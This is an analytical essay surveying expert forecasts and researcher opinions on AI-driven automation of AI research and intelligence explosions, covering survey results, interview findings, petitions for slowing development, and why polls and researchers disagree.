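In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel on AI that includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which happened in September 2026.

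These experts had left a 40 percent chance that it would take more than fifteen years, although one such event does not prove a 60 percent forecast wrong. They also underestimated AI's progress in programming. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

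The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. Careful forecasters should update in this way, but people who have had to revise their forecasts in the same direction several times could reasonably ask whether the latest ones are still too low.

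In August 2025 METR published a small study, run with the same institute, of a question much closer to the singularity. METR asked forecasters for the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast. It measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms double what each unit of computing power achieves, effective compute has risen fourfold. The question was whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring at least as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

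Eight experts on AI forecasting gave this threefold acceleration a median chance of 20 percent, and ten superforecasters gave it 8 percent. METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI proved better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters went up to 18 percent, but the experts only to 20.5. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to manage such projects, or thought that doing so would not be enough. They did consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

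With groups this small, one changed answer can shift a median noticeably. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, so their 20 percent figure is weak evidence of what the field thinks. The forecast will be settled soon, because the last two-year period that could qualify starts in January 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is short of threefold, although METR used a different measure.

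### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys rarely record why people hold their views. To find out, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), speaking to each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

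Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often limited computing power, which came up in 11. Some interviewees thought a shortage of good data would be the limiting factor. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. More than a year later, Epoch AI's test of invention suggested the same.

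Most interviewees at leading companies saw a clear path to automating research by steadily improving existing methods. Those at universities were more divided, and several thought that major obstacles remained. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changes a field. The student reasoned that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so, and that having one takes deeper intelligence than brainstorming simple ideas. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, which he regarded as an enormous search through possible settings, with the results fed back into the search.

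The difference between companies and universities was therefore a tendency, and the study is a weak basis for estimating its size. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found some through searches for papers on recursive self-improvement and ten through acquaintances and recommendations, so people who had never taken the subject seriously were unlikely to be among them. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the interviewees by opinion, and a single author identified the themes in the transcripts. The interviews are more useful for showing what researchers say about each other.

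Both camps had explanations for the other's views. University researchers described a culture in which decades of broken promises about AI had made doubt respectable. One professor said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A doctoral student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the companies, people discussed the possibility regularly, with their leaders' encouragement. A researcher who had left one of the companies said that people there remember how fast AI has improved and how earlier arguments against such progress proved false.

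### How many want to slow down

Researchers' views on how fast AI should advance have changed along with their forecasts. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35 percent said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39 percent said faster progress would, and 27 percent chose the current speed. In a University College London poll a year later, four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent were in favor. About 70 percent of the AAAI's respondents in 2025 disagreed that AGI research should stop until someone can guarantee full control of the results.

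By November 2026 the balance seemed to have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Nobody can say how much of this apparently large change is real, because "slowing or stopping" combines two quite different policies and the earlier polls had no question about either in those words. Measuring the change would require putting the same question to the same kind of sample.

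By July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Only people who agree with a petition sign it, so the number doesn't measure how common the view is inside the companies. But the signatures do show that some insiders now fear runaway progress, a fear that was largely confined to outsiders such as Hawking when Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in 2015.

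A researcher may want AI development to slow down because of job losses or cyberattacks while doubting that runaway self-improvement will ever happen. But anyone who was sure that self-improvement would stall would have one less reason to ask for a slowdown.

### Who answers and what they are asked

Polls disagree partly because of how the pollsters ran them. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. If half of the respondents hold an opinion and the views of everyone else are unknown, the true share in the whole group could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. To reduce this problem, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation. They found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people,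 so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. These findings make a severe distortion unlikely, though a moderate one would be hard to detect.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. A skeptic and a believer could therefore both quote the survey accurately and give dates decades apart. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

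Some participants disliked the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey's questions about human extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Katja Grace answered that it is important to know whether most researchers consider such a risk real. Van Erven's criticism applies less to the question about an intelligence explosion, which specifies a mechanism and a speed.

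Readers can also mistake what a number refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists estimated, on average, that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of the scenario, but corrected the report after critics objected. The two can differ substantially, because a panelist could expect 23 percent of the panel to say that rapid progress had happened and still be certain that they would be wrong.

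### Access, money and reputation

Company researchers work with models months before anyone else sees them, which may be why they expect more. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected the companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, which would widen the gap in knowledge. If access explains the difference, university researchers should change their minds once strong models are released, and some have. Conitzer, a professor of computer science, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that the abilities of today's best systems make it seem plausible. Aaronson reversed his position after results that anyone could read about.

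A company researcher who uses an unreleased model every day knows what it can do now, but can't learn from using it whether its successors will improve at an accelerating rate, because that depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Company staff also have money at stake, since those who own shares gain if outsiders believe that their company is about to automate research. Skeptical interviewees pointed out that investors reward companies for ambitious claims, while reviewers reward professors for criticism. The financial explanation fits *Pacing the Frontier* badly, since its signatories asked for ways to slow their own employers down, although warning that a product may become too powerful also advertises it. Universities have incentives too, and one company researcher said that academics feared losing funding if they talked about such things.

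The pollsters were not neutral either. Etzioni ran an institute founded by the man who had written "The Singularity Isn't Near". Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which support work on the risks of advanced AI, paid for the survey by Grace and colleagues. These ties help explain why Etzioni's poll offered "never" as an answer and the Grace survey asked in detail about extinction, though they don't make the answers false.

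Researchers also can't easily tell whether working at an AI company makes people believe in an intelligence explosion or whether believers apply for the jobs. Several interviewees said that deep believers tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, university researchers would become more skeptical on average even if nobody changed their mind, and a survey comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect of access and money. Following the same people before and after they change jobs would separate these explanations.

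Geography seems less important. In all three rounds of the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people significantly sooner than did those who had studied in North America. A professor from China, however, told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or far off, and that Chinese companies cared more about applications. The two accounts may differ because the survey question concerned ability, or because many of the researchers educated in Asia no longer live there.

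### The company the idea keeps

Some computer scientists may object less to the claim itself than to its association with religion and transhumanism. Fisher and Severini recount that Kurzweil described the singularity as humanity's "destiny" and expected intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturated the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Critics accused him of presenting a religion as science. Others object to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect it to eugenics and authoritarian politics.

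Later writers who shared many of Kurzweil's expectations dropped his vocabulary, partly for this reason. Researchers can therefore reject "the singularity" in a poll while accepting most of what it refers to. The chairs of the AAAI's 2009 panel put the phrase "coming singularity" in quotation marks. Two of the 25 researchers in the interviews disliked even the term "intelligence explosion", while another defended "singularity" as a good word that people mock. A survey could measure the word's effect by describing the same event to half its respondents as a singularity and to the other half in neutral language.

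Fisher and Severini think the disagreement comes mainly from three questions that technical training does not answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and what path technology follows in the long run. Two engineers who know the same facts about a model will still make opposite forecasts if one sides with Modis about S-curves and the other with Kurzweil. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about AI's dangers, instead attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists mostly to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini conclude that governments should consult a wider range of experts about where AI is heading.

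The forecasts that METR collected support this explanation in one respect. The experts' median forecasts were above 18 percent for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year, while the superforecasters' medians were all below half a percent. A gap remained even when both groups were told to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, so they were disagreeing about how societies respond to technology.

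Once they assumed that AI could do a month of research, though, the same two groups came much closer to agreeing on whether AI progress would speed up. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed also moved their forecasts by 13 years after one year of better models, which people with fixed views of history would not have done. Views of history explain disagreements about what superintelligence would do to the world better than they explain disagreements about whether machines can build it, and researchers change their minds on that second question when they see new results.
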